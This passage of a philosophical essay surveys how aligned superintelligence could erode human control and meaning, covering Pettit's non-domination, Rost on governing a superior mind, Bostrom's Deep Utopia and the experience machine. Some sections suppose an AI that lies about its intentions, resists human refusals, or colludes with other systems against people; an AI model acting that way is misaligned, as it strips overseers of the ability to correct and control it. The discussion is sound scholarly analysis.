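The top-up policy leaves everyone who would have earned less than a million with the same amount, while each dollar a person earns under the flat policy still adds a dollar to their total. The flat gift in Yudkowsky's example is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, but it may constrain you less because you still control the total. The bottom row shows a case Yudkowsky doesn't discuss, in which the top-up machine gives nothing to people who would pass the target anyway. They keep control over their total, and only people who would have fallen short lose it.

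### Does it matter how the helper reasons?

In a variation on this example, a machine wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $1,000,000. You receive the same gift as under the flat policy, do the same work and end up equally rich. But the machine would have given you more if it had predicted that you would earn less. On Yudkowsky's account, it therefore leaves you with less control, although nothing in your life is different. The value of help then seems to depend on the reasoning behind it, and it is hard to see how a well-meaning machine could satisfy people who care about that.

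Yudkowsky replies that we only sometimes care about results alone. He wouldn't mind whether he or a machine cured cancer, as long as somebody did. But he cares about making his own way in life, and the helper has to respect that preference even if it depends on how the helper makes its decisions. He adds that different reasoning usually leads to different actions. For example, a machine that wasn't aiming at a total of one million would be unlikely to give $250.

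Readers of the essay suggested a better answer, which is that it matters what the machine would have done if you had worked more or less, and whether your results would have differed in proportion. This is less strange than caring about an algorithm, and people already care about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if a judge would have ruled for you whatever the evidence, you didn't get a fair hearing, even if the ruling was correct.

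Another reader pointed out that your future depends on you even with the top-up machine. Your bank balance ends up the same either way, but if you work, you get a career and a small gift, and if you don't, you get a fortune and a life of idleness. This seems right, so we have to know which results a machine has secured before we can say how much control anyone has lost.

Suppose the schoolteacher's machine also tutors her pupils, giving each exactly as much help as they need to write a decent essay by the summer. In a good year, she teaches them nearly everything and the machine only spends a few minutes teaching them about commas. In a year when she is exhausted, the machine does most of the teaching. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if someone stood ready to make them do it anyway. By similar reasoning, the teacher deserves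 credit for the good year, but how well her pupils write by the summer no longer depends on her.

Her pupils have good reason to prefer this arrangement, and it would be wrong to deny it to them so that she could feel important. So it isn't always bad when a result no longer depends on someone's choices. But that person does lose something when they wanted to bring about the result themselves, and they lose more as the machine secures more such results.

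Hedonists count less control over one's life as a loss only if it makes someone feel worse. In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord asked whether two people in the same brain state could have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky answered that in his sense of the word they could, for instance if one was in love with a real person and the other with a puppet with no feelings.

Ideal-value alignment already accounts for any considered wish to run one's own life, but the causal argument complicates the function V. The flat gift and the machine with the exact target can produce the same events everywhere outside the machine, so V would also have to depend on what the machine would have done in other circumstances. A system that simply carries out requests has no reason to account for this unless someone thinks to mention it.

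Yudkowsky's other worry, that trust in help removes the motive to try, needs a different remedy. He mentions children who have a hundred million dollars in a trust fund and never become strong, though he notes that this doesn't happen to all of them. Like people who receive the flat gift, these children add to what they have with every dollar they earn, but they don't need the money. So the more generous machine may leave people freer but less inclined to use their freedom.

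A superintelligence could pretend that it wouldn't help. Yudkowsky observes that this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each headed the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly than they did, but people want to control their lives, not just believe that they do. Yudkowsky is also wary of altering people so that they keep trying. He would rather change their surroundings, and suggests a world with better rules that are the same for everyone. Whether people who stop trying also lose their abilities is a separate, empirical question.

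### The kind master

The flat-gift machine leaves your total up to you, but it might be able to take everything back tomorrow. A long tradition in political thought holds that this power alone would make you unfree.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit traces the tradition to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*. A kind master might let the slave do almost anything, but the slave was still unfree because the master could withdraw that permission at any time. Pettit and other "republicans", who take their name from the Roman republic, therefore define freedom as non-domination.

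Pettit says someone interferes with your choice if they remove one of the options, replace it with another, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. Suppose an employer could fire you for your political opinions but lets you say what you like at election time. You speak with the employer's permission, so you aren't free. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need to flourish, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough protection against domination when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

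On the rival view, which philosophers call negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody actually stops you from doing what you want. A benevolent superintelligence might never stop anyone from doing anything they cared about, so someone who held this view could find little to object to.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of future machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks that people who work on making AI friendly are in effect trying to bring about that outcome. But even a kind owner who gives a pet the run of the house can shut the door at any time. People who depended on a superintelligence in this way would have a reason to anticipate its wishes and avoid displeasing it, as many employees do with a boss. Sparrow concludes that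 if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican theory to AI already in use and argues that it exposes people to unaccountable power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people who are tired of making decisions let a machine choose their dinner, job, partner and vote. It calls them "happy slaves". On Pettit's account, the fact that they gave up their freedom willingly makes no difference to whether they have a master now, though it would matter a great deal whether they could change their minds.

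### A machine that could not want to do harm

A master's kindness is fragile. He may lose his temper, run into debt, or die and leave the estate to a cruel son. Suppose instead that a superintelligence reliably promotes people's interests and by design can never have any other goal. It is harder to say that such a machine dominates anyone.

In 1997 Pettit wrote that power is arbitrary if those who hold it can use it as they please, without having to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A machine that can't help tracking people's interests doesn't seem to fit this description. Sparrow argues that a machine that could harm people if it wanted to still dominates them, even if it never will turn against them. Sparrow accepts that a machine that couldn't turn against people might leave them free, but doubts that anyone could build one, or that something with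 such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Fixing a machine's goals forever would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests were slightly wrong.

The doubt about agency is the weakest part of this view. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Many religious believers also hold that God can't want to do evil, yet they still consider God an agent.

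A defender of the machine could also borrow a distinction that Pettit uses against critics. He holds that someone who already has the power to interfere with you dominates you, however unlikely they are to use it, but that nobody dominates you yet if such a person merely might turn up one day. Suppose that caring about people is so basic to the machine that a version without this care would be a different machine. Then "it could turn on us" only means that a different and worse machine might one day take its place, which is a reason to worry but isn't domination on Pettit's account.

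I expect most republicans would reject this defence, because they want people to control the power they live under, and good motives don't give people that control. Pettit now stresses that "arbitrary" power means unchecked power, whether it does good or harm. In a 2012 book he also treated paternalism as a clear case of domination. On his view, if I act on my interpretation of your interests instead of your own interpretation, I dominate you even if I am right. A system with ideal-value alignment does what Pettit objects to whenever it overrules what you think now. A system that follows your present preferences comes closer to deferring to you, but it may be able to stop doing so. Under intent alignment, the operator gives the orders, so if the system obeys, the operator becomes everyone else's master.

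People would also need to know that the machine's goals really are fixed. Pettit thinks a dominated person has two reasons for concern: one depends on how likely interference is, and the other remains however unlikely it is. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Frank Lovett and Pettit add that societies should make non-domination itself as probable as possible. A proof about the machine's design would reduce the chance of harm, but people who couldn't check the proof would have to trust whoever told them it was correct, possibly the machine itself.

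### Would a perfectly good master be so bad?

Luck has a more general objection to Sparrow. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so would a perfectly good God, who would be even more powerful and impossible to overthrow. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. A consistent republican could accept this, and some atheists say they are glad to have no such ruler. But people who would welcome a good God have to find a mistake in the argument.

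Luck suggests that we should want "optimal" freedom, and thinks it is a mistake to assume that we should want as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom leaves room for a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so, which Luck compares to the power parents have over children. In one example, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests gives people a life of luxury. They grow decadent and fearful, and eventually attack every other civilization that might threaten them. In a second version, the machine is able to stop them, and does. That machine dominates humanity, but the future it produces is clearly better.

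The example shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that domination does no harm, and Luck agrees that people would be less free. The example also concerns harm to others. Almost everyone thinks that somebody should be able to stop a war of extermination, but it doesn't follow that somebody should be able to stop adults from making their own mistakes. The analogy with parents is weakest in that case, because children grow up and leave. Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Luck and Sparrow therefore disagree partly about how much freedom is worth, and settling that would require weighing freedom against the diseases that such a machine might cure.

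### Contesting a superior mind

Republicans accept some forms of power, including the state's. States constantly interfere with people, by taxing them and putting them in prison, but Pettit thinks a state can do this without dominating anyone if its citizens share control over it. The constitution has to stop the state from confining people within its borders or singling out individuals for special treatment. Citizens must also be able to choose who governs and to contest decisions in the courts, in the press and on the streets.

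Pettit proposes a test for whether a political system protects each person. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your home. The system passes if you have good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, even if you hate it. That means a properly working system in which you have an equal share of control would have reached the same decision without any ill will toward you. An aligned superintelligence could decide without ill will, since it might be more impartial than any parliament. But if nobody could appeal against its choice with any hope of success, you would have no share of control.

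*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether people could have such a share. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. It sincerely tries to do the job, human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Formally, this is the sort of arrangement republicans ask for.

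Rost compares the superintelligence with an independent central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, have economists on their staff who understand its explanations, and can change its mandate. Each of these checks works even if another is weak. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, the checks would fail together, because they all require people to judge how well it is doing. People might not know which events it had caused or be able to follow its reasoning. Better tools for looking inside it would help if its reasoning were only hidden, but not if it were beyond human understanding. Its job would also tend to grow, through democratic decisions. After it had done well with the treaty, legislatures might sensibly put it in charge of shipping, then trade, then energy.

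Rost concludes that republican theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that it needs new work to cover a case where they don't. A theory designed for humans may have been bound to lead to this conclusion. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't automatically fail everything. This is fair, but it doesn't show that standards suited to institutions such as central banks are the right ones for a machine.

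I think understanding matters less here than Rost suggests. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery, and people could keep a right to refuse a machine's plans without following its reasoning, even if they might use that right badly. The harder problem is what would make the machine accept a refusal. If it could easily resist but chooses not to, people have a veto only by its permission, which puts them back under the kind master. If it couldn't resist, it is much weaker than the superintelligence that most of this literature describes.

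Human institutions face a milder version of this problem. An army could overthrow most governments, and citizens rely on soldiers not wanting to. Pettit accepts that protection can be incomplete, and that social norms and the fear of losing other people's respect can be enough to restrain the powerful. But soldiers need one another's cooperation and have to live among the citizens afterward, whereas a single superintelligence would need nobody's cooperation. Rost suggests that several systems might check one another, which would bring the situation closer to the human one, provided they didn't combine against the people they were supposed to protect.

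### Is domination the right complaint?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should object to power merely because its holder could misuse it. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Niko Kolodny calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other worries, that somebody will invade your body or property and that you rank below somebody in a social hierarchy. The slave of a kind master has little reason to fear invasion but plainly ranks below the master, which Kolodny thinks is why the example moves us.

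Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors, which could make a large difference to Sparrow's argument. An avalanche could bury a village, but the villagers aren't its inferiors. If a superintelligence is a thing in the same sense, its power over people gives them a reason to worry about what it will do, and alignment is meant to address that worry. They would have no further complaint about their status, except against any humans who controlled it. But Kolodny's remark is about collectives and "artificial persons" such as states, and it isn't obvious that a single machine that thinks, plans and talks to people belongs in the same category.

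Kolodny thinks that institutions can make unequal power acceptable, so a machine's power over people might be acceptable even if the machine could be their superior. According to a review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, two of the conditions are that officials have no more discretion than their job requires and that the people under them have an equal opportunity to influence how they use their power. An aligned machine might keep to its job more strictly than any official. The condition about influence is harder to meet, because giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't give anyone an opportunity to influence the machine.

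In his 2023 book, Kolodny also argued that republicans can't say when anyone is free. If others dominate you whenever they could interfere with you, then everyone is always dominated, since their neighbors could join forces against them. Pettit replies that neighbors who haven't joined forces aren't yet an agent with the power to do anything. He says they dominate you only if each knows that the others would back them up, as hostile racists in a café might when you walk in. This answers the objection for scattered neighbors, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't dominate us, because a superintelligence would already be a single agent and would know what it could do.

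Pettit tests Kolodny's view with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's account, unequal power makes Nora an inferior only if Torvald uses or welcomes it, or if she submits to it. So if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having the power, and Nora refused to defer to him, her problem would be over. Pettit thinks she would still have a complaint, and I agree. But her case differs from ours because Parliament could take away Torvald's power without making anyone sicker or poorer, while a superintelligence's power over people would come from the same abilities that let it help them. The complaint against a superintelligence could therefore be sound, and people might still have good reason to put up with its power.

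### Doing without agents

If the trouble is that a superintelligence would have a will of its own, developers could try to build something other than an agent. One writer on AI safety takes this view in a short essay against superhuman agents. Even assuming that the agents have something close to ideal-value alignment, the writer predicts a kind of existential catastrophe, though one of the better kinds, because people would no longer determine their own future. The writer would prefer machines that add to human intelligence while people decide what to do with it.

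A reader asked why we don't object to countries in the same way, since a country is already far more capable than any of its citizens. The writer answered that people can identify with other humans, and that an artificial agent probably wouldn't be much like a human. Republican political philosophers have a better answer, which is that citizens can vote a government out.

The best reply compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Everything people do follows those laws, yet their decisions are still their own. People might likewise make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence maintains. It could even give them a simulated world with unbreakable rules, in which no superintelligence had ever existed.

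Comparing a superintelligence to physical laws counts against the claim that autonomy is impossible wherever a superior agent exists. But the comparison holds only for a superintelligence that sets general conditions, as gravity does, and leaves the results to people. The top-up machine instead predicts what you will do and adjusts its help so that you end up with a million dollars. The comparison also doesn't answer the argument from power, because physical laws have no will, while whoever maintains a simulated world may be able to switch it off.

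*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own, on grounds of safety rather than autonomy. A system that only answered questions would do fairly well on both arguments, because outcomes would depend on how people used its answers, and something without a will can't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. The people who controlled access to it still could. The paper also notes that the leading companies are increasingly trying to build agents. Every developer would have to forgo them, because a single superhuman agent would be enough to bring the problem back.

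## The view that people would have nothing left to do that matters

People could keep full control of their lives and still find that nothing they did made anything better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that humanity builds superintelligence safely, shares its benefits and uses it well. Human effort would then serve no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and he asks what people would live for in such a world.

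This problem comes from the machine's abilities rather than its goals, so it arises under all three meanings of "aligned". If a machine can do something better than you can, doing it yourself is no longer the best way to get it done, whether the machine follows your orders, satisfies your present wants or pursues what you would want on reflection. A system with ideal-value alignment might leave some tasks to people, but people would be doing those tasks because the system had held back from doing them.

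In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. He wonders whether people without these necessities would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give their lives structure.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

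Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" to mean the loss of jobs when machines can do everything people now do for pay, better and more cheaply. A few jobs might survive because customers care who does them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). But Chace notes in a review of Bostrom's book that conscious machines could take even the jobs that customers would otherwise reserve for conscious workers.

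According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial". Children and retired people don't have jobs, and nobody thinks they have failed. Bostrom's remedy is a culture that prepares people for leisure by teaching them to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation. Such a culture has been slow to arrive. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would hardly need to work by now, but Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps a quarter less. They took most of the productivity gains as extra consumption, much of it meant to outdo the neighbors. The desire to outdo others has no limit, since two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht. But wanting more money wouldn't save people's jobs if nobody had a reason to hire them.

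Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for unpaid activities, including leisure and looking after oneself. One can test how far it reaches by supposing that a machine can deliver an activity's result and asking what reason remains for doing the activity oneself.

Many people exercise to stay healthy. If tiny robots could condition people's muscles and hearts during sleep, that reason would disappear. Someone who runs because she likes cold air and her running club would still have a reason to run.

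Shopping does worse on this test. A system that could predict your taste better than you can would pick a coat you liked more than any you would have found yourself. You might still enjoy browsing, but part of the fun is the chance of finding something good, and the system would already have found you a better coat.

Learning would remain necessary for longer because it is technically hard to replace. To install a language directly in someone's brain, a machine would have to read and rewrite perhaps trillions of connections between cells without damaging what was already there or changing the person too much. Bostrom thinks that only a mature superintelligence could do this, and that until then people will have to learn by reading, thinking and talking. With such a machine, nobody would need to study to know something.

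Raising children is the hardest case because doing it badly harms someone else. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* relates Bostrom's argument that if an artificial nanny were better for a child in every way, "D.I.Y. parenting" would always do the child some harm. A father who insisted on raising his daughter himself would be putting his need for purpose ahead of her good.

Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the likelier sources of purpose to survive. A robot that replaced a parent would break off an existing relationship between two people, and something would be lost even if the child never noticed the difference. This is a good reason not to replace a parent whom a child already loves, but a weaker one in the case of a newborn, who has barely begun a relationship with anyone and could form the first one with the robot. Parents could also leave fevers to the robot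 and keep the bedtime stories for themselves. The robot would read the stories better too, but the child might reasonably prefer to hear them from her father, because his being her father matters much more than his skill. Chace adds that even if parenting still had a point, it couldn't fill a life that lasted for centuries.

### Bostrom's answers

Bostrom thinks life in such a world could be very good, and he builds his case in layers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander presents the layers as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what would count as cheating.

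The bottom layer is pleasure, which advanced technology could provide without hangovers or addiction. Bostrom calls pleasure intellectually uninteresting but thinks it may be the most important thing of all, and he expects that many who look down on it would change their minds if they tried it. They probably would, but this is weak evidence that pleasure is so important, because almost anyone who took a sufficiently pleasant drug would come to approve of it, whether or not it was good for them. Bostrom himself sees a limit to pleasure in the case of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain so that carving chair legs delights him, and who has finished hundreds of thousands of them. Bostrom thinks Peer's life is boring even though Peer is never bored. Hedonists have to reply that this doesn't affect how well Peer's life goes for him.

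Bostrom next adds "experience texture", which means taking pleasure in something worth contemplating, such as a beautiful object or a deep truth. Some traditional pictures of heaven are like this. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art far beyond our understanding. They might eventually run out of new kinds of beauty, but Bostrom points out that some pleasures don't depend on novelty. A cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one a century earlier. Experience texture addresses the objection that bliss would be empty, but it doesn't satisfy people who want to do something.

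People can do things for their own sake. *New Book Summary*, a short digest of the book, lists games, art and relationships. A woman who sings because she loves singing still has a reason to sing when a machine sings better. She would lose her reason if she sang to give her town the best music it can hear, even if her singing sounded the same.

Bostrom proposes artificial purposes for people who want to strive for something. Golfers, for example, adopt the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes using a club, so carrying the ball to the hole doesn't count. People in a post-instrumental world could adopt many such goals that rule out help from the machine. Reaching them would take effort and skill, and people could fail, though nobody would need them to succeed.

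Bostrom's last layer is meant to meet that need. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants Ann to climb a mountain by herself. No machine can do this for her, so Ann has a real purpose. Alexander finds the idea gimmicky, especially in a version where one person pledges to be sad unless the other climbs. Bostrom admits it is "a bit hokey" in this bare form but thinks subtler cases are common. If a man lets a machine write his speech for a friend's wedding, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is excellent. Robots that performed a community's rituals would not keep its traditions alive.

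The wedding speech is a more convincing example than the mountain. The couple want their friend's own thoughts because of who he is to them, not to keep him busy, and they would want them in any world. Ties like these answer the worry better than anything else Bostrom offers, because other people really would miss something if you didn't act. But occasions like a wedding speech are rare, and the ties depend on people continuing to prefer one another to machines. Bostrom suspects that a generation raised with artificial companions might regard that preference as a hang-up.

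He also expects people to notice reasons for acting that they now overlook. He thinks urgent problems such as pain and injustice hide "quiet values", such as honoring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, the way sunlight hides the stars.

Even with all these layers in place, a life might lack meaning. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value. People whose effort was redundant couldn't meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good, which they would have better opportunities to do than we have. Hammerton finds this plausible but undefended, and makes the same complaint about Bostrom's suggestion that great happiness could make up for a lack of meaning. Judging that would require a way to weigh happiness against meaning, which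 Bostrom doesn't give.

### New problems, work and need

Chace doubts there will ever be a solved world. In the past, every solution revealed several new problems, and Chace expects this to continue. Chace prefers "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a world that is very good and gets a little better every day.

But new problems would give people something useful to do only if people could help solve them. *What if Everything Goes Right?* (Burke 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that this caused a crisis among mathematicians. Mathematics won't run out of problems, but machines may solve the next ones too. Deep redundancy could therefore occur even while problems remain, if machines are better than people at solving them.

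Alexander suggests that politics might be an exception. People would still have to settle questions such as whether the law should let someone enter a wilderness where no machine will rescue them. A superintelligence could predict how they would vote after careful thought, but many people want to take part in such decisions as well as benefit from a good result.

Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning and values of human life, and notes that people have traditionally realized themselves through work. If "work" means paid employment, people who are happily retired are a counterexample, and if it means serious effort to make something, people could keep working in a post-instrumental world even if nobody needed what they made. Karl Marx, the best-known defender of self-realization through labor, gave composing music as an example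 of really free work and insisted that it took intense exertion.

The objection is much stronger if "work" means doing what others need. A nurse's work matters because her patients are ill. If a superintelligence cured every disease, she would lose something that no hobby could replace, but it would be cruel to keep people ill so that she could look after them. The value of being needed usually depends on someone else having a problem. The loss is real, but it is a poor reason to prefer a world in which the need remains.

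People may also differ in how much they would mind this loss. Bayesian Investor (*Book review*, 2024) points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger reply to the problem than Bostrom's main arguments. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom's concerns are those of academics in rich Western societies, and that Bostrom says little about honor, conquest or having countless descendants, which other cultures have cared about more. Hanson expects future values to change at least as much as technology does. By contrast, Chapman (*Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, 2026) expects that humans will not be "all that different" if they survive and remain human. If Chapman is right, many people will feel the loss, at least at first.

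### Is chosen difficulty a sham?

Artificial purposes can look like pretence. A golfer might devote a lifetime to getting a ball into a hole, though nobody needs it to be there. Bostrom raises this objection himself and calls such purposes "fake" in some sense.

The philosopher Bernard Suits defended games against this view in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On his fuller account, a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. It also has permitted means of reaching that goal, rules that forbid more efficient means, and players who accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. Someone who walks around a fence because the landowner insists on it does not meet this last condition,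 unlike a hurdler who jumps over hurdles she could run around.

Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply every good instantly and nobody has any psychological troubles. One inhabitant gets bored and decides to build houses. He could have a house immediately, but he chooses a less efficient way of getting one because he wants to build it, so his carpentry is a game. The same goes for a scientist who refuses to look up an answer that the machines already have. Suits concluded that game playing is what makes such a utopia worth living in and is therefore part of the ideal of existence.

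Bernard Suits's conclusion that people in utopia would have only games left to play is too strong. He defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Friendship, listening to music and watching the sea don't fit that definition, and they would still be worth having in utopia. But Suits explains well why a golfer isn't a fraud, since the golfer knows that nobody needs the ball in the hole and tries to get it there because trying is worthwhile. A carpenter in utopia who told himself that his family would freeze without the house he was building would be deceiving himself, because machines could build them one. Suits saw the danger of this kind of self-deception. Near the end of his book *The Grasshopper*, the title character has a vision in which people decide that their lives aren't worth living if they are only playing games, and begin to persuade themselves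 that handmade houses are more valuable than machine-made ones.

Many people still play chess, Burke notes, though the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. E-sports, or competitive video gaming, have become a large business although computers can easily beat the players. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites a forecast that they will bring in nearly $11 billion a year by 2032. But Burke warns that professional chess has largely become the art of imitating a machine. Chess players also live in a world where most people still have to earn a living, so their example doesn't show that games could be enough to fill a whole life. *The Economist* offers aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired as models, but all of them relied on other people's work, and many monks thought that God required their prayers.

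Alexander doubts that sport would survive a complete understanding of the human body. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly how much you could lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would hold no surprises. A few people with ideal genes would follow the ideal plan, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. This would certainly spoil the contest for spectators, but it would matter less to the lifters, because thousands of people run marathons with no chance of winning and a fair idea of their finishing time. Alexander makes a better point that if technology could rebuild bodies and anyone could buy stronger arms, players would have to agree on which arms are fair before they could compete.

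John Danaher makes a broader case in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He considers two futures for people who no longer need to work. In one, they merge with machines to stay useful, which he thinks would prolong many of the evils of working life. He prefers the other, a "virtual utopia" in which people stop competing with machines at practical tasks and devote themselves to games and invented worlds. He calls it virtual because little of practical importance depends on the outcome, whether or not a computer simulation is involved. He holds that the players' choices, feelings, friendships and skills are still real, and that they can become better people by learning patience, fairness and courage.

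Courage is the hardest of these to fit into a world without danger. Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if the injured climber regrets the choice and shouts for help. If the machines rescue the climber, the climber was never in much danger. If they don't, they let someone who is begging for help die so that other people's climbs will feel serious. Most people would probably accept a world with less courage to avoid that.

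### The experience machine

Danaher's defense of games relies on the difference between doing something and only seeming to do it. If that difference doesn't matter, a machine could give everyone the feeling of a useful life. The standard test is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He asked whether you should plug into a machine that would give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You wouldn't know that you were in the tank.

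Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is not any kind of person. If he is right, hedonism is false, because the machine would provide at least as much pleasure as real life.

Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's 1974 version to 79 people, and only 16 percent said they would plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Even without them, refusals outnumber acceptances by more than three to one.

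Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has, is a more serious difficulty. People may refuse the machine because they want to keep their present life, whether or not it is real. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. He told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

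Weijers saw that the reversed story has its own bias, because the life people already have is the one in the machine. He therefore asked 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave 81 people a similar story in which both lives would be equally happy.

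| Choice | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Your present life or Nozick's machine | 16% | 84% |
| Reversed: real life not described | 46% | 54% |
| Reversed: real life in prison | 87% | 13% |
| Reversed: real life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Boris: machine much more enjoyable | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Boris: both lives equally enjoyable | 10% | 90% |

De Brigard told The Chronicle of Higher Education that people value the life they are used to, even if it is entirely virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still holds that such biases can explain the preference for reality, and points to virtual worlds such as *Second Life*, where users find meaning. But the people in his experiment may have had a better reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would have meant losing everyone they thought they knew. The version that offered them a millionaire's life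 in Monaco also doesn't show whether they expected that life to be more enjoyable than their own.

Rowland's result is the most informative because the study held pleasure constant. Of the 81 people, 73 chose reality, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that people care only about how life feels. But when two options are otherwise equal, even a slight preference decides the choice, so the 90 percent figure measures how many people care about reality, not how strongly they care. Weijers's result suggests that about half of them value a large gain in pleasure more than reality.

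None of this proves that reality is good for people. The surveys are small, and they record what people value, which isn't always what is valuable. The argument has to be that the best explanation for such a widespread preference is that reality is in fact valuable. Attitudes might also change as virtual worlds become more familiar.

The experiments also don't isolate people's objection to being redundant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing on Hands and Cities, notes that such cases often leave out important details, such as whether the simulated world contains other conscious people and how mistaken you are about the real one. A person in Nozick's tank has no real friends, is deceived about nearly everything and does nothing, and someone who refuses to plug in could be objecting to any of these. A chess player in a post-instrumental world has a real opponent, knows what is going on and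 makes her own moves, and lacks only the knowledge that somebody needs her to play. So the preference for reality, if it is sound, supports Suits and Danaher, because real games give people most of what the tank lacks. A better test of Bostrom's problem would offer a choice between two equally pleasant real lives, one full of needed work and the other full of games.

### Exercising abilities and achieving things

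Aristotle argued that living well consists in virtuous activity and not just in being virtuous, because a virtuous person might sleep through an entire life and nobody would envy that. Philosophers called perfectionists have developed this into the view that a good life crucially involves developing and using human powers of thought, feeling and agency. On that view, it matters a great deal whether people in a post-instrumental world do anything, but it needn't matter whether anyone depends on the result, since a pianist uses as many of her abilities in an empty house as in a concert hall.

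The philosopher Richard Kraut used to defend this kind of perfectionism but, according to Theunissen, now thinks that activity matters only through its effects on conscious experience. In *Two Puzzles*, Kraut (2024) finds something right in the hedonist idea that only conscious experience can make life better or worse for us. If he is correct, a perfect simulation of playing the piano could be as good for someone as playing it. The people who advised Boris mostly disagreed, at least when nothing else was at stake.

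Theories of achievement may explain what the simulation would leave out. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that a person achieves something by competently bringing about a result through a difficult process. On her view, a process is difficult if it takes enough intense effort. She thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and the capacity for reason, even when the result itself has little value. Climbing to the top of a mountain is an achievement, but taking a helicopter there is not, even though the view is the same.

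In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka uses Suits's definition to explain the value of games. A good game is difficult by design, because its rules forbid easier ways to reach the goal. Hurka connects difficulty with complexity. A chess player has to carry out a plan made up of smaller plans, each with steps that must fit together, and doing this well takes more skill than a simple task such as tying a shoelace.

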